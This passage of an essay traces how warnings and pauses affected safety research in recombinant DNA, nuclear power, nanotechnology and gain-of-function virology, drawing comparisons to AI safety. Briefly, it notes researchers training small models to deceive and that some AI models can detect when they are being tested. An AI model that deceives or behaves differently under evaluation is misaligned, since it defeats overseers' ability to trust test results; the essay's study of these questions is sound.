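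Some scientists who gave warnings came under pressure within their own profession. In 1971 Andrew Lewis, a young NIH virologist, wanted other laboratories to acknowledge the hazards of his hybrid viruses before he sent them samples. Watson, who ran Cold Spring Harbor, approached him at a meeting and listed ways to force him to hand them over. The Harvard Crimson's *Gene Envy* (1977) reported that junior scientists at Harvard risked their careers if they objected to the work of tenured colleagues. Ursula Goodenough, an associate professor of biology, withdrew from the argument because she "didn't want to lay my head on this particular block". Berg and Baltimore had far more standing and could issue a warning without losing their careers. The scientists who came under pressure wanted stricter controls than their colleagues did, and their opponents feared for their own research rather than worrying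 about alarming the public.

### What Asilomar left out

Berg's committee restricted the agenda to laboratory accidents, leaving out germ weapons, the alteration of human genes, and the question of who should decide. Science for the People, an activist group that included some prominent geneticists, sent an open letter arguing that biologists could not regulate the field alone and that the pause should continue until the public had a say. Copies circulated, but nobody formally discussed the letter. Alexander Capron, a law professor, told the conference that weighing risks against benefits was a decision for society and that the people present were not competent to make it.

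The omission of weapons looks worst in hindsight. A spokesman for the Soviet delegates closed the meeting by saying that a politically divided world could still have an undivided scientific community. In those years, the Soviet Union was building a secret programme that used genetic engineering to develop germ weapons. The Asilomar rules could not have affected it, because they depended on researchers wanting to avoid harm.

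Robert Sinsheimer, a Caltech biologist who attended Asilomar, raised another objection that laboratory rules did not settle. In comments recorded in a *Summary of the Proposed Guidelines for Research on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, he argued that new organisms would eventually escape and that nobody could then recall them. Escaped bacteria would keep reproducing, whereas a government could stop factories from making the pesticide DDT.

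The narrow agenda had a good argument behind it. Scientists could test whether a weakened bacterium survives in a mouse, then change the rules in light of the result. No experiment could settle whether people ought to alter human genes, and a four-day conference on that question would probably have agreed on nothing. But the excluded questions came up again in public debate. Ethan Signer, an MIT biologist who debated Berg on television in 1977, said the real issue was whether to do the work at all. Evidence about mice did not answer his objection, just as feeding studies later failed to satisfy the opponents of GM crops.

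The public also handled the subject better than many scientists had feared. The Cambridge review board, whose members included a nun and an engineer, reached nearly the same conclusion as the NIH. If scientists had invited people like them earlier, Berg might have had to travel less.

### How far the case resembles AI

Luis Campos, a historian of science quoted in *Distillations*, sees the gene-splicing controversy reflected in today's controversy over AI. In both, some of the people who best understood a powerful technology disagreed about its dangers and warned the public about their own work. The polyoma test also closely resembles experiments in which AI safety researchers train a small model to deceive.

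Recombinant DNA research was funded and controlled very differently from AI. The NIH paid for the great majority of it, so the agency could enforce its guidelines by withholding grants, without a new law. Industry had hardly begun to use the technique. No single funder has that power over AI, and the companies that build the most advanced models have investors who expect a return. These companies would lose much more from a voluntary pause than Berg's colleagues did, who lost a few months of experiments and kept their salaries.

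The safety tests were also unusually cheap and conclusive. The NIH spent $250,000 on a secure building where a small team could measure infection in mice, and the K-12 bacterium changed little from year to year. AI evaluators have to start again with each new model because a reassuring result for one may not hold for the next, and some models can detect when they are being tested.

The biologists recovered quickly from their warning largely because the danger turned out to be small and they could prove it. Fredrickson insists that nobody should judge Asilomar by that outcome, since the people there could not have known it. If AI is as dangerous as its critics fear, good safety tests will make the warnings more alarming, and safety researchers will have no reassuring results like the healthy mice to show a worried city council.

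## Nuclear power and its safety research

Gene-splicing's reputation recovered within a few years, but large parts of the public have feared nuclear power for half a century. Reactor safety researchers need money, expensive test equipment and students who expect a career. All three depended on an industry that had almost stopped growing in the West by the 1990s.

### Warnings before the accidents

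In the early 1970s Henry Kendall and Daniel Ford of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaign group, warned that reactors' emergency cooling systems might fail. If a large pipe broke and the cooling water escaped, the fuel could melt and release enough radiation to kill thousands of people. At public hearings that began in 1972, some of the government's own safety researchers turned out to share these doubts. The Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, tightened its cooling rules at the end of 1973. Congress abolished the commission the next year and gave its regulatory work to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had its own research office.

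Alvin Weinberg, the director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, pressed for reactor safety. He recalled that Chet Holifield, a powerful congressman who championed nuclear power, told him that if he was worried about reactor safety, it might be time to leave nuclear energy. Weinberg soon lost his post. This happened years before most Americans turned against nuclear power.

### The American research budget

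The accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979 began with a stuck valve. Operators misread what was happening, and about half of the reactor's core melted, though little radiation escaped. Within the year, American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants and improve training. The political scientist Joseph Rees later called the companies "hostages of each other", since a second accident at any plant could have ruined them all. In 1989, three years after the far worse accident at Chernobyl, reactor operators worldwide founded a similar association. Both still exist, but they mostly share operating experience and do little research.

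Research budgets held up less well. The first three figures below come from the National Academies' *Sponsors of Commercial Nuclear Research and Development*, and the last from the NRC's *Briefing Office of Nuclear Regulatory Research* (2000).

| Fiscal year | NRC spending on research |
|---|---|
| 1975 | $52 million |
| 1981 | $209 million |
| 1986 (planned) | about $108 million |
| 2000 | about $42 million |

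This looks like a burst of spending after an accident, followed by neglect, but the accident explains only part of it. The most expensive item was the Loss-of-Fluid Test facility (LOFT), a small reactor in Idaho that researchers could deliberately starve of cooling water. The NRC was already paying for it in 1975. Idaho's laboratory received about 40% of the research money that year and 39% in 1981, but less than 18% in 1986, after the NRC had decided to end LOFT. Idaho's losses therefore came to at least

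(0.39 × 209) − (0.18 × 108) ≈ $62 million,

or about three-fifths of the total cut.

The accident at Three Mile Island had a clearer effect on what researchers studied. Before it, they had concentrated on the sudden break of a large pipe. Afterwards, they turned more to complicated accidents, melted cores and the escape of radioactive material. Spending on risk assessment doubled between 1981 and 1986 while the whole budget halved. To free money for this work, the NRC cancelled its research on advanced reactors and cut its research on waste and the health effects of radiation. Its spending at universities fell by two-thirds.

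The Department of Energy had more money but spent little of it on the safety of existing reactors. It budgeted about $50 million for this in 1986, and most of that went on decommissioning LOFT and on removing and analysing the damaged core at Three Mile Island.

By then the United States planned to close all its large test facilities for current commercial reactors. The National Academies' *Eliminating Barriers to an Effective Program of Nuclear Safety Research* found almost no research on human factors in the NRC's budget, seven years after an accident in which operators had played a large part. The Academies' committee put much of the blame on the NRC's management and admitted it did not know how much money would be enough. It also thought weak public support for nuclear power made careers in the field uncertain and so reduced the supply of researchers.

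Consumer prices nearly doubled between 1981 and 2000, so the NRC's research budget fell by almost 90% in real terms, though the budget figures for the two years may not cover exactly the same activities. In 2001 most members of an outside panel agreed that funding was at "a dangerously low level", according to the NRC's *Role and Direction of Nuclear Regulatory Research*. Those who gave a figure put the shortfall at $4 million to $12 million a year. Utility executives sat on the panel alongside Edwin Lyman of the Nuclear Control Institute, a group critical of the industry. Lyman's presence contrasts with the GM crop dispute, in which some opponents destroyed safety trials.

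The NRC's funding also tied research to the industry's fortunes. Congress originally funded the agency from general taxes but later made reactor owners cover most of its costs through fees, so each reactor closure left fewer owners to pay. The Union of Concerned Scientists objected when the NRC dropped research on fire risk in a later round of cuts to save $935,000. AI safety has a similar weakness, since many of its donors hold their wealth in AI companies.

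Some of the decline was reasonable. In 2004 the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards judged that the research "may well be near the minimum needed", but it thought that work on the strength of containment buildings had largely answered its questions and could shrink. An industry that keeps running the same reactors will eventually need less research on some subjects. But the benefits of research can take decades to appear, and nobody can list the unexpected benefits that the cuts prevented. For example, Ashok Thadani, the NRC's head of research, told the commissioners in 2000 that his office had started studying how reactor parts age without foreseeing that the results would help it decide whether to extend reactors' licences.

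### Test facilities and students

In 1992, the Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), a body of mostly rich countries within the OECD, began reviewing the loss of safety research. In *Nuclear Safety Research in OECD Countries* (2001), NEA experts named three facilities that might close within a year or two: PANDA in Switzerland, PKL in Germany and SPES in Italy. Such facilities imitate parts of a reactor but use electric heaters instead of nuclear fuel, so researchers can study a loss of cooling without risking a release of radiation.

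At FARO, a facility at the European Commission's research centre in Ispra, Italy, researchers studied what happens when molten reactor fuel meets water. The centre announced FARO's closure before the experts had finished writing. They called the facility unique and said that important safety questions remained open. Many countries had also ended or sharply reduced their research on how radioactive iodine behaves in an accident.

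Their remedy was to share costs between countries, and it partly worked. PANDA and PKL survived and hosted international experiments. By 2011 the NEA was running 17 joint projects on nuclear safety (NEA, 2011). Ten years later, the NEA's *Nuclear Safety Research Support Facilities for Existing and Advanced Reactors* (2021) credited the earlier reviews with helping to save important facilities, but it also reported new losses. One was the Halden reactor in Norway, which closed in 2018. The 2001 review had presented it as a model of international research.

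Students also left the field. In the United States, undergraduate enrollment in nuclear engineering fell from 2,095 in 1977 to 1,001 in 1991, according to The Scientist's *Undergraduate Enrollment Drop Threatens Nuclear Science*. By about 2000 Britain had no specifically nuclear undergraduate courses left, though the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, reported that the number of students with some nuclear content in their degrees had held steady. The IAEA Bulletin's *The Best & Brightest* (2001) noted that France, which got over 75% of its electricity from reactors, expected no shortage of young graduates. The French had lived through Chernobyl too, so the contrast suggests that students were responding to job prospects at least as much as to fear.

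### Germany after its last reactor

Germany is the hardest test case because it closed its whole nuclear power industry. A coalition of Social Democrats and Greens began the phase-out after taking office in 1998. A later government postponed it, then reversed course after the Fukushima accident in Japan in 2011. The last three power reactors shut down in April 2023.

The German government did try to keep the country's nuclear expertise. The Federal Environment Ministry's *Strategy for Competence Building and the Development of Future Talent* describes a plan, adopted by the cabinet in August 2020, for teaching, research, careers and the preservation of knowledge in reactor safety, dismantling and waste storage. GRS, the country's main nuclear safety organisation since 1977, has survived and now also studies fusion and artificial intelligence, according to its *Profil 2025* (2025). In December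 2025 the environment ministry, BMUKN, was still inviting applications for research on waste disposal and on reactors, including new designs in neighbouring countries.

Universities have done less well. In *Interview mit Dr. Thomas Walter Tromm* (2024), published in the industry journal *atw*, the head of a large nuclear safety programme in Karlsruhe said that public and political scepticism had made teaching less attractive and led universities to close professorships over the previous 20 years. The German Chemical Society (GDCh, 2026) adds that grants in nuclear chemistry last three or four years and mostly pay for doctoral students, so universities train experts but create very few permanent posts for them.

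Practical experience of running reactors is also disappearing. Germany built 46 research reactors, of which six were still operating in 2025 (Niedzwiedz and Schmidt, 2025, *Managing the safety of research reactors*). Four of the six produce no more than two watts each, enough for teaching but little else.

In February 2026 the German government's three advisory commissions on radiation protection, reactor safety and nuclear waste issued their first joint appeal. SSK, RSK and ESK's *Competences for preparedness, safety and progress* (2026) warns that Germany has been losing its expertise for years and asks for long-term research funding. The commissions' members work in these fields, so they want more money for them. The appeal also includes no count of the specialists who have left. Still, the government's plan was more than five years old by then, and its own advisers did not think the plan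 had solved the problem.

Expertise in dismantling reactors and storing waste has the best chance of lasting, because the waste will need attention for many decades whatever voters think of nuclear power. Expertise in operating reactors is more vulnerable to public opinion. Germany also needs people who can judge the safety of reactors just across its borders, which its phase-out did not close.

### Fear, money and accidents

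The industry's decline began with economic problems, not fear. Demand for electricity was growing more slowly than utilities had expected, and construction costs were out of control. The Congressional Budget Office later calculated that 75 American reactors begun between 1966 and 1977 cost, on average, about three times the original estimates. Utilities placed their last reactor orders for decades in 1978, and they eventually cancelled every reactor ordered after 1973. Spending by the nuclear division of the Electric Power Research Institute, the utilities' joint research body, also peaked in real terms in 1978. American enrolment in nuclear engineering had peaked in 1977, two years before the Three Mile Island accident.

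Three Mile Island made these problems worse. The NRC demanded changes to plants that were still under construction, which added delays and interest payments. Part of the cost problem was therefore a response to the accident, so the damage can't be neatly divided between fear and cost.

By the 1990s the other causes were stronger. The Clinton administration cut nuclear research because it preferred energy efficiency and alternative sources, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy Policy* (2000). Gas and coal plants were cheaper to build than reactors. In 2001 the NEA's experts listed the lack of new plants, deregulated electricity markets and other economic pressures as the main forces acting on the industry. Governments had cut safety research, assuming companies would do more of it, but the companies had not always made up the difference.

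Predictions of disaster played a smaller part than any of this. Kendall and Ford's warning led to stricter rules, and utilities kept ordering reactors for several more years. The public reaction that hurt the industry followed real accidents, so the case is limited evidence about the effects of warning of something that has not happened. An accident also gave safety researchers a melted core to study and made it hard for politicians to deny that the work was needed, which a prediction could not have done.

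### Whether lost capacity returns

Nuclear engineering at American universities has already revived once. In the early 2000s utilities began planning new reactors, and surveys by the Oak Ridge Institute for Science and Education (ORISE) show that student enrollments rose again. The figures up to 2013 come from ORISE's *Nuclear Engineering Enrollments and Degrees Survey, 2013 Data* (2014) and the rest from a later ORISE survey.

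| Year | Bachelor's degrees in nuclear engineering | Doctorates |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 268 | 74 |
| 2008 | 454 | 127 |
| 2013 | 655 | 147 |
| 2019 | 622 | 194 |
| 2021 | 444 | 174 |
| 2022 | 454 | 208 |

Bachelor's degrees in nuclear engineering more than doubled in eight years, then fell back to their 2008 level. Those years included the Fukushima accident, a glut of cheap shale gas and, in 2017, the abandonment of two half-built reactors in South Carolina. Doctorates, which matter more for research, kept rising and in 2022 reached their highest number since 1966. Students therefore return within a few years if they see a future in the field. But universities had closed departments in the meantime, and by 2022 Cincinnati and Maine had ended their nuclear programmes or were winding them down, according to ORISE's *Nuclear Engineering Enrollments and Degrees Survey*.

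In the present revival, political support for nuclear power has returned faster than safety capacity. In May 2025 President Trump signed orders to speed up the licensing and construction of reactors. Around the same time, his administration proposed a budget that would have cut the Department of Energy's nuclear office by 25%, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, which campaigns for advanced reactors. One of the orders also directed the NRC to reduce its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which had found research close to the minimum in 2004, to the smallest size the law allows. Governments that want reactors quickly may see safety reviewers mainly as a source of delay.

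Statement's *Germany Left Behind in Nuclear Power* reports that European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen again favours nuclear power, while German Chancellor Friedrich Merz calls his country's phase-out irreversible. According to Clean Energy Wire's *Germany's new energy minister rules out return to conventional nuclear*, his energy minister, Katherina Reiche, doubted that companies would invest even if the government reversed its policy, because they wouldn't trust the decision to last. A student choosing a degree, or a university deciding whether to refill a professorship, has the same reason for caution. Large test facilities need an even longer commitment, and neither revival has brought back LOFT or FARO.

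## Nanotechnology and the "grey goo" warning

The effect of warnings is easier to isolate in nanotechnology than in nuclear power, where it is hard to separate from the effect of accidents. Nobody has built the machines described in nanotechnology's most famous warning, so they have never hurt anyone. The warning also came from the technology's best-known enthusiast, who wanted research on those machines to go ahead.

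### Molecular machines that copy themselves

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), K. Eric Drexler, then a research affiliate at MIT, proposed a molecular machine called an assembler. It would hold reactive molecules in chosen positions until they bonded, whereas chemists usually mix molecules in a liquid and let them collide at random. An assembler could in principle build almost any stable structure, including another assembler. Drexler later called this kind of production molecular manufacturing.

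The ability to self-copy would make assemblers cheap, but Drexler also saw it as a danger. In his example, a replicator takes 1,000 seconds to copy itself. Ten hours is enough time for 36 doublings, which gives

2³⁶ ≈ 69 billion replicators.

After two days of unlimited growth, the replicators would outweigh the Earth. Drexler noted that a real population would run out of materials or energy long before then, but he worried about replicators that could feed on living things. These might spread like pollen and reduce the biosphere to dust within days. People interested in nanotechnology called this the "grey goo" problem.

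In *You have been 'grey gooed'* (2004), Drexler recalled that he had expected readers to be so taken with the benefits that they would ignore the risks, and had sketched a worst case to prevent that. He and Christine Peterson founded the Foresight Institute to prepare society for such technologies, and it later wrote safety guidelines for molecular manufacturing. The same small group promoted the technology and did much of the early thinking about its dangers.

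### Joy's essay and the federal programme

In January 2000, President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative, which coordinates American government spending on the field. That April, *Wired* published *Why the future doesn't need us*, a long essay by Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy (2000) argued that robots, engineered organisms and nanotechnology were more dangerous than earlier weapons because they could copy themselves. He quoted Drexler's passage about the biosphere and thought the breakthrough to assemblers, which still don't exist, was quite likely within 20 years.

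Joy proposed that scientists give up some of the most dangerous research. Drexler, by contrast, thought the potential for abuse meant the United States and its allies had to do the research first. By December 2003 Joy had moved closer to this view and told *Wired* that the "good guys" needed a head start, as Foresight Institute's *TNT Weekly* reported.

Michael Crichton brought the idea to a wider public in 2002 with *Prey*, a novel about swarms of tiny robots that hunt people. But the public did not turn against nanotechnology. In a 2004 national survey, Michael Cobb and Jane Macoubrie found that over 80% of Americans had heard little or nothing about it, and that 40% expected more benefits than risks, while 22% expected more risks.

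Government funding also continued. The National Nanotechnology Initiative's total rose from $464 million in 2001 to an estimated $1,391 million in 2007. Bergeson and Hutton report in *NNCO Releases NNI Supplement to President Biden's 2025 Budget* that the cumulative total exceeded $45 billion by the 2025 budget request.

### Two ways to avoid "another GM"

Officials and scientists still feared a backlash, largely because they had just watched Europeans reject genetically modified crops. *The Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (2003), a House Committee on Science document for a hearing that April, reprinted a National Academy of Sciences panel's warning that the nuclear and GM food industries had ignored public concerns and "suffered the consequences". The panel thought molecular biologists had done better by discussing the issues openly.

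Vicki Colvin, a chemist who ran a centre at Rice University on nanotechnology's environmental effects, told the committee that the GM industry had gone from "wow" to "yuck" to "bankrupt". She dismissed the plot of *Prey* as fiction but said that fear of such things could cripple nanotechnology even if no harm occurred. She proposed studying the real hazards early and publishing the results. Langdon Winner, a political scientist, wanted panels of ordinary citizens to question the researchers and advise on policy, much as the French panel on GM crops had done.

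Other supporters of nanotechnology hoped to avoid a backlash by distancing the field as far as possible from anyone who talked about grey goo. Their approach was compatible with Colvin's, and both prevailed. Research on the toxicity of nanoparticles gained funding, while research on molecular manufacturing, including its dangers, lost what little official standing it had.

### Smalley's objections

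Richard Smalley was the most prominent scientist to reject Drexler's ideas. He shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering fullerenes, cage-shaped carbon molecules, and he worked at Rice, like Colvin. He read *Engines of Creation* in 1991 and credited it with starting his interest in nanotechnology. *Nanotechnology* (Baum, 2003) introduced an exchange of letters between the two men in *Chemical & Engineering News*.

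Smalley had argued in *Scientific American* that an assembler would need many tiny "fingers" to control all the atoms in a reaction. They would not all fit (the "fat fingers" problem), and atoms would stick to them instead of going where they should (the "sticky fingers" problem). Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. Enzymes and ribosomes, the molecular machines in living cells, position whole molecules without them.

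Smalley answered that enzymes work in water and cannot make steel or silicon crystals. Drexler then described a factory without water or enzymes, in which conveyors and mechanical arms would bring molecules together. Smalley thought that pushing two molecules together would usually produce the wrong reaction, and that very few reactions would be useful. Drexler had detailed calculations but no working assembler. Smalley had good reasons for doubt but did not prove that every possible design would fail.

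Smalley also cared about the effect on the public. Drexler quoted him as saying that "this fuzzy-minded nightmare dream" must not scare people away from nanotechnology. In his last letter, Smalley described reading 30 of the best essays that Houston schoolchildren had written before he gave a talk. Nearly half assumed that self-replicating robots were possible, and most of the children were deeply worried about them. "You and people around you have scared our children," he wrote. Drexler had warned him that trying to calm people with false claims of impossibility would expose scientists to a "destructive backlash", but no such backlash came.

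### The study that Congress dropped

Both sides could have submitted to an independent review, which Drexler asked for in the exchange and Peterson had suggested at the April hearing. The House then passed a nanotechnology bill by 405 votes to 19, according to NIH's *H.R. 766 Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003*. The House version called for a study of whether molecular manufacturing was feasible and, if so, when it might arrive.

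The final law, which President Bush signed in December 2003, called for a study of "molecular self-assembly" instead. In self-assembly, molecules arrange themselves without a machine to place them, as water molecules do when they form ice. Adam Keiper, writing in The New Atlantis in 2004, pointed out that scientists had already achieved self-assembly, so a study of its feasibility would not show whether Drexler's proposal could work.

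An industry group, the NanoBusiness Alliance, had asked for the change. Nathan Tinker of the Alliance told the journalist Howard Lovy that the group's leaders had complained about the House's version to Senator John McCain's staff, according to a collection of statements by Rawstern (2003), in *Molecular Nanotechnology*. The reason Tinker gave was that the government should concentrate on technologies likely to reach a market within about 15 years.

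His colleague Mark Modzelewski was ruder. He said that scientists and Congress had no interest in "Drexler's futuristic sci-fi notions" (Foresight Institute's *NanoBusiness Alliance spokesman attacks MNT*) and compared the claims of one of Drexler's allies to a drunk's belief that bugs were crawling under his skin. The hostility was directed at the people who gave the warnings, as in the 2026 attacks on METR, while nanotechnology kept its funding.

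Keiper found it ironic that the industry benefited from the promises in Drexler's *Engines of Creation* but disowned its warnings. Members of Congress had voted for the money partly because they believed in Drexler's vision. One of them spoke of moving from an age of miniaturisation to "an age of self-replication".

### Money for nanoparticle safety

Nanoparticles were already in sunscreens and other products, and they can behave differently from larger pieces of the same material. For example, wearing a silver bracelet is harmless, but swallowing too much nanoscale silver can turn people blue. When Colvin testified, hardly anyone was studying such effects. She guessed that less than 1% of the nearly $1 billion a year that the government spent on nanotechnology went to studying its social, ethical and environmental consequences. In 2002, the Environmental Protection Agency had set aside $500,000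 for research on environmental harm but received only a handful of proposals, compared with over a hundred for its call for useful applications.

The initiative began to count research on environment, health and safety separately in 2005. These rounded figures come from its annual budget supplements.

| Fiscal year | Environment, health and safety research |
|---|---|
| 2005 | $35 million |
| 2006 | $38 million |
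| 2007 | $48 million |
| 2008 | $68 million |
| 2009 | $75 million |
| 2010 (request) | $88 million |
| 2011 (request) | $117 million |

The amounts up to 2010 total about $352 million, in line with the figure of over $350 million that the National Nanotechnology Initiative published with its 2010 request. Safety's share of the whole programme rose from about 3.5% in 2007 to 5.5% in 2010. In the 2016 request it was 7%, or over 10% with related projects, according to the National Nanotechnology Initiative. The 2011 request included $15 million for the Food and Drug Administration, the first time the agency had sought money specifically for nanotechnology through the programme (2020 Science's *US government kicks nanotechnology safety research up a gear* (2010)).

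The early figures are somewhat inflated. In 2008 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, found that 22 of the 119 projects counted as safety research in 2006 were mainly about something else. But later spending grew by far more than such misclassification could explain. The research also produced unwelcome results. In 2008 Craig Poland and colleagues reported that long carbon nanotubes injected into the abdomens of mice caused the same kind of inflammation as asbestos.

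Talk of grey goo may have helped to win this money, since Colvin opened her written testimony with *Prey*. But she could also point to asbestos and DDT, where companies had ignored hazards and later suffered the consequences. The ETC Group, the campaign organisation behind the "Terminator" label for GM seeds, was also demanding a moratorium on new nanomaterials because nobody had tested them properly. Nanoparticle research would probably have grown without Drexler or Joy, though perhaps more slowly.

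### Research on runaway replicators

Very little research was done on the scenario Drexler had warned about. The most detailed early study was Robert Freitas's *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy* (2000), "ecophagy" being his word for replicators consuming the living world. He calculated that replicators would give off heat as they converted living matter, so a fast outbreak would be easy to detect. One slow enough to warm the planet by only about 4°C would take around 20 months, which might give people time to respond. He recommended monitoring for outbreaks and banning some experiments. The Foresight Institute published the study, and no government programme took up the work.

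In June 2004, Drexler and Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology published a paper that largely withdrew the accidental version of the scenario. They argued that molecular manufacturing did not need free-roaming replicators. A desktop factory full of fixed machinery would be simpler and more efficient, so nobody would have a reason to do the hard engineering that a runaway replicator required. Drexler still held that a runaway replicator was physically possible, but he called grey goo an "obsolete distraction" and said the chief danger was deliberate misuse of the technology, such as building new weapons.

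Drexler still thought it would have been irresponsible to describe the benefits without the risks. He regretted the catchy name and wished he had described the desktop factories sooner. He also blamed the argument over grey goo for "denial and polarisation" that had hindered research. The research was his own, so he was not a neutral witness.

The official study went further than the industry group had wanted. The committee behind the National Research Council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006) found self-assembly feasible for materials and simple devices, then chose to consider molecular manufacturing as well. It explained why self-assembly alone cannot make very complex things. If each part has a probability *p* of going wrong, the chance that all *n* parts are right is

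(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With an error rate of one in a million parts, about 37% of objects with a million parts would be flawless, but only about one in 22,000 objects with ten million parts would be. Complex manufacturing therefore needs a way to correct errors, as living cells do.

The committee found some experimental evidence that atoms could be placed individually. In 2004, for example, Australian researchers had put single phosphorus atoms at chosen sites in a silicon crystal. But the committee saw a large gap between such slow, difficult work and cheap mass production. It concluded that nobody could yet predict how fast, accurate or efficient Drexler's factories would be, and favoured funding experiments over more theory. The Foresight Institute welcomed this in *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing*, but no large federal programme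 followed.

Private donors remained somewhat interested in the dangers. In *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, a later review for philanthropists, GiveWell judged that grey goo would require deliberate design and that the underlying technology might not be feasible.

### The warning or the physics

Drexler's critics may have rejected molecular manufacturing simply because they thought it wouldn't work. Physicists had told Joy it wouldn't around 1990, long before his essay made grey goo famous. In *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, written for what is now Coefficient Giving as part of a study of how to build up research on AI risk, Muehlhauser (2017) thought that doubts about feasibility might fully explain why molecular nanotechnology grew slowly as a field.

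Muehlhauser also suggested, tentatively, that Drexler's supporters had made enemies unnecessarily. They sought a popular audience before they had done much technical work, and dismissed mainstream chemistry. Chemists resented the attention and wrongly suspected that it had brought in a lot of money. They responded with what he called "boundary work", efforts to keep the newcomers out of the profession.

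He found the same pattern in cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope that future doctors can revive them. Biologists who studied the effects of cold kept cryonics supporters out of their professional societies, according to a history by a supporter. Cryonics posed no threat of extinction, so Drexler's group might have been treated the same way even if it had never mentioned grey goo.

The timing supports this too. If fear of runaway replicators had been the main obstacle, Drexler's retreat in 2004 should have made his research more acceptable, and it did not noticeably do so. (Stigma can outlast its cause, though, so this is only moderate evidence.)

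Doubts about the physics only partly explain the fight over the study. As Keiper argued, people who were sure that Drexler was wrong should have welcomed an official chance to prove it, and one review would have cost very little in a programme approaching $1 billion a year. Smalley's remarks about frightened children, and the industry's eagerness to distance itself, suggest that the study's opponents also wanted people to stop discussing the subject. The most likely explanation is that chemists would have kept molecular manufacturing out of the main programme anyway, and that fear of public alarm made its opponents resist even an inquiry.

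The harm to safety research depends on whether assemblers are physically possible. Studies of runaway replicators were worth very little if assemblers are impossible, but if they are possible, a field with billions of dollars left the study of its worst dangers to a few people it had publicly ridiculed. AI safety researchers are now harder to dismiss in this way because they can test systems that already exist.

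## Pauses on research that makes viruses more dangerous

Virologists can make the viruses their critics fear, and some do so to prepare for pandemics, whereas nobody has built the replicators that Drexler described. The critics, mostly epidemiologists and biosecurity experts, have warned since 2011 that an altered virus could escape from a laboratory and kill millions of people. The American government halted some of this research in 2014 and again in 2025. Both times, it also stopped studies that a leading critic or its own reviewers thought safe.

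### Bird flu in ferrets

H5N1 bird flu has killed about half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spreads between people. In 2011 Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin found that a few mutations let bird flu viruses spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as stand-ins for humans. The two groups wanted to know whether wild viruses could change in the same way, and which mutations to watch for.

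The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel that advises the American government, at first asked journals to leave out details that someone could use to copy the work. It changed its mind in March 2012, and both papers came out that year. Akst recounts in *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research* that the dispute meanwhile led flu researchers to stop such experiments for a year. Officials used the time to write new safety guidelines and a procedure for deciding which H5N1 studies to fund. As after Asilomar, scientists who had stopped voluntarily resumed their work under stricter rules.

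### The pause of 2014

The next halt followed a series of accidents. In 2014 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) exposed its workers to anthrax and sent a deadly flu virus to a laboratory that had asked for a mild one. NIH found smallpox that had been forgotten in a freezer for decades. None of these accidents involved "gain-of-function" research, which gives an organism a new or stronger ability. According to NSABB's *Recommendations for the Evaluation and Oversight of Proposed Gain-of-Function Research* (2016), most such research raises no serious safety concern, but the accidents revived the argument about the research that does.

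On 17 October 2014 the White House stopped new funding for projects likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or more transmissible among them through the air. SARS and MERS are often fatal lung diseases caused by coronaviruses. Officials also halted existing work under government contracts and asked scientists with grants to stop voluntarily.

NIH first identified 18 projects that the pause might cover (U.S. Government, 2014), but the number changed as researchers and officials went through the details. When the pause ended, NIH director Francis Collins said it had stopped 21 projects. *A Federal Ban on Making Lethal Viruses Is Lifted*, a New York Times article, reports that ten of these received exemptions, five for flu and five for MERS. Seven of the exemptions came within about two months, so a third of the projects soon resumed. The other 11 projects never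 got an exemption, and by 2017 Collins thought them "probably obsolete", according to Newser's *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over*.

The MERS projects had the clearest protective purpose. MERS was killing people in the Middle East, and researchers lacked a good animal model of it, so scientists were adapting the virus to make mice ill in order to test vaccines and drugs. Their experiments fell under the pause because the rule covered harm to any mammal, including mice. The Department of Agriculture decided that its studies of highly dangerous bird flu were exempt because they used poultry.

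Thomas Inglesby, a biosecurity expert and prominent critic of the ferret studies, supported lifting the pause on the coronavirus work because nobody was trying to make those viruses more contagious in people. NIH approved the five MERS mouse studies the day after a public meeting about them, according to KRCU's *NIH Allows Restart Of MERS Research That Had Been Questioned* (2014). In January 2020 Timothy Sheahan and colleagues reported that the antiviral remdesivir had reduced disease in mice infected with a mouse-adapted MERS virus, and doctors were soon giving the drug to COVID-19 patients.

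The pause's effect on surveillance is less clear. Officials had not meant to stop the monitoring of natural flu viruses, but their announcement was confusing enough that NIH sent clarifying letters to everyone it had originally contacted. At a meeting recorded in NSABB (2014), a journalist asked whether any surveillance was on hold, and an NIH official declined to discuss particular projects. The CDC decided that its work on vaccines and drug resistance fell outside the pause. The Congressional Research Service's *A Federal Pause in Potentially Risky Influenza Research* raised the concern that the pause's wording might also cover research on seasonal flu vaccines.

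The head of the funding agency could grant an exemption only by finding in writing that the research was "urgently necessary" to protect public health or national security. At NIH, a request went through a programme officer, an internal committee and an institute director's office before it reached the agency's director. The advisory board asked for a faster procedure. Mark Denison, a coronavirus researcher, told the board that few laboratories were affected but that the effect on them was large.

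The MERS researchers could point to an outbreak and the support of a well-known critic. Research with more distant benefits had a weaker claim to urgency, however useful it might prove. Fouchier asked the government to define the experiments of concern more precisely so that he could continue the rest, instead of applying for an exemption. Officials had planned a one-year pause, but it lasted 38 months.

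### The risk of an escape and the value of the research

In 2014 Inglesby and the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, then at Harvard, published an estimate of the danger in the journal *mBio*. Past records suggested about two accidental infections for every 1,000 years of work in a high-containment laboratory. They put the chance that one infected worker would start widespread transmission of a contagious flu at between 5% and 60%. The yearly chance of a pandemic from one laboratory was therefore between

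0.002 × 0.05 = 0.0001 and 0.002 × 0.6 = 0.0012,

or roughly between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. Given how many people a severe pandemic could kill, they calculated an average of 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths for each year that a laboratory did such work.

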